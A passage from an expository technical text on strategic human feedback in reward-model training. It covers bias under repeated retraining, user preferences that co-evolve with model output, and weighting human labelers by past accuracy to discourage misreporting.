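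Contributors to a shared process who collect comparisons on the deployed model's responses could all pick up the same bias without misreporting anything. Testing their reward models on pairs of responses that differ only in the suspect feature would reveal the bias, as would comparisons on responses from an unrelated model. Comparing the reward models with each other would not reveal it.

Hahm and colleagues tried repeated retraining as a remedy. In each round, they added comparisons of the latest model's replies and trained a new reward model. The bias grew quickly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and hardly at all in the fifth. By then nearly all the new replies contained the keyword, so the comparisons no longer favored it. But the quality of the replies also improved more slowly. The researchers created the link between keyword and quality on purpose, and it is not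 yet known whether such links arise in ordinary training.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study both channels together. In each round of their model, users pick favorites from several generated items, and the operator retrains on the picks. The users' preferences then move a fixed fraction of the way toward the average features of the new model's output. When each user chooses from very many items, the update is

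$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{\tau r_t(x)},$$

where $r_t(x)$ is the users' current score for item $x$ and $\tau$ measures how decisively they choose. This is the compounding update of an operator that keeps replacing its reference model, except that the scores now change as well.

If the operator trains only on users' picks, every item has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that item and users have come to prefer exactly that item, however little they liked it at first (Theorem 3.2). If the features are distinct, an item that starts with a large enough lead in both output and preference takes over completely (Theorem 3.3). If the operator mixes in enough fixed reference data, the process reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point (Theorem 3.9).

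The theorem requires almost all of the training data to be reference data. Users' picks can make up at most about 0.3% of the data at $\tau = 1$, and roughly one part in ten billion at $\tau = 5$, the value used in the experiments. In practice, much less reference data was enough. Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator for 20 rounds with simulated users who initially preferred airplanes. Without reference data, airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to over 95%. With 90% reference data, the ten kinds of image stayed nearly equally common. Starting with a preference for cats led to a similar result.

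These runs are better evidence for lock-in than for changing tastes. The simulated users' preferences moved 1% of the way toward the model's output per round, so they covered less than a fifth of the distance in 20 rounds. The users had also favored one kind of image from the start. The setup assumes a single preference for all users, and groups with different preferences are left to later work.

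Payments deter misreporting less effectively when preferences change between rounds. Under VCG payments, a small distortion of size $d$ lowers a contributor's payoff in that round in proportion to $d^2$, but it moves the model in proportion to $d$. If the new model shifts other groups' preferences even slightly in the contributor's favor, the benefit in later rounds is also proportional to $d$. Some small distortion is then profitable overall, even though honesty is the best choice in each round considered alone.

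### Weighting contributors by past accuracy

Repetition also gives the operator a record of each contributor's submissions. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use such a record to make honesty pay without money. In each round, every labeler reports the probability that one response is better than another, and the operator trains on the weighted average of the reports. Later it observes a verdict $p$ of 1 or 0 on each pair from customers' experience. It then multiplies labeler $i$'s weight by

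$$1 - \alpha \times \text{average of } (\hat p_i - p)^2,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the report and $\alpha$ a small step size.

Suppose a labeler believes the first response has a 0.7 probability of turning out better. If it reports $q$, its expected squared error is $0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = (q-0.7)^2 + 0.21$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. Reporting 1 instead raises the expected error from 0.21 to 0.30. With the step size of about 0.12 that Hao and Duan recommend for five labelers and 100 rounds, an honest labeler ends with about three times the expected weight of one that always exaggerates this way.

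They measure success by regret, which is the total squared error of the weighted average minus that of the single best labeler in hindsight. For $N$ labelers and $T$ rounds, they prove that regret is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}},$$

so the average regret per round approaches zero. Under plain averaging, regret can grow in proportion to $T$: if one labeler is always right and the others are usually wrong, the average never learns to follow the first. The median has the same weakness.

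The bound takes a long time to become useful. Reporting 0.5 every time gives an error of 0.25 per round, and with five labelers the bound on average regret falls below 0.25 only after 116 rounds. At one round a week, an interval Hao and Duan mention, that takes more than two years. Their simulations converge faster than the bound requires, but use randomly generated preferences.

In their May 2026 extension, Hao and Duan apply the rule to questions that sensors can settle later, such as whether a road was congested. If the sensors are wrong with probability at most $e$, a labeler's best report is within $e$ of the truth, and average regret rises by at most $2e$. The operator can also choose to ask just one labeler per round, selected with a probability based on past accuracy. Regret still grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, though in simulations this version took about 2,500 rounds instead of 500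 to identify the best of five labelers.

The extension also shows that Hedge, a standard method that shrinks weights exponentially with the error, gives labelers a reason to exaggerate. A labeler with a belief of 0.7 would report about 0.81 at a learning rate of 1, but only 0.71 at a rate of 0.12. A third method, which estimates the true answer from the reports, rewards labelers for siding with the majority.

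A more accurate newcomer eventually overtakes an established labeler, but slowly. With five labelers and 500 planned rounds, a newcomer with a tenth of the established labeler's weight and an error lower by 0.1 may need up to 431 rounds under the guarantee. The operator still has to start newcomers at a low weight. Otherwise, because weights begin at 1 and only fall, a labeler with a bad record could register again and outweigh everyone who stayed.

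Both papers assume that labelers want to maximize their expected weight over time. A contributor to a shared model, however, wants weight only to influence the outcome, and in the last round it has no future weight to protect. The weight it earned through a good record also makes a misreport in that round more effective. Suppose the party with an ideal of 0.4 has earned three times the weight of the party reporting 0.9. An honest final report gives an outcome of 0.525, but a report of about 0.23 gives 0.4. With equal weights, it could have lowered the outcome only to 0.45.

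The rule also requires a ground truth that is revealed later, and there is none when labelers simply differ in taste. Hao and Duan assume that a labeler's own preference is also its prediction of that truth. But a cancer hospital may prefer detailed answers while knowing that most customers will choose brief ones. Suppose customers choose the brief answer 80% of the time, the trauma hospital reports a probability of 0.9 for it, and the cancer hospital reports its own preference as 0.1. After 100 rounds with a step size of 0.12, the cancer hospital has less than 1/400 of the trauma hospital's weight. It could keep its weight by reporting what customers like, so the rule creates the same pressure toward the majority as peer prediction.

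An operator could still use past accuracy for judgments that it can check against facts, such as whether a medical claim is correct or a piece of code runs. It would ask each contributor for two reward models, one for correctness and one for taste, and adjust only the weight given to the correctness model. Contributors would then have a reason to present their tastes as facts, so the operator would have to decide itself which questions belong to which model.
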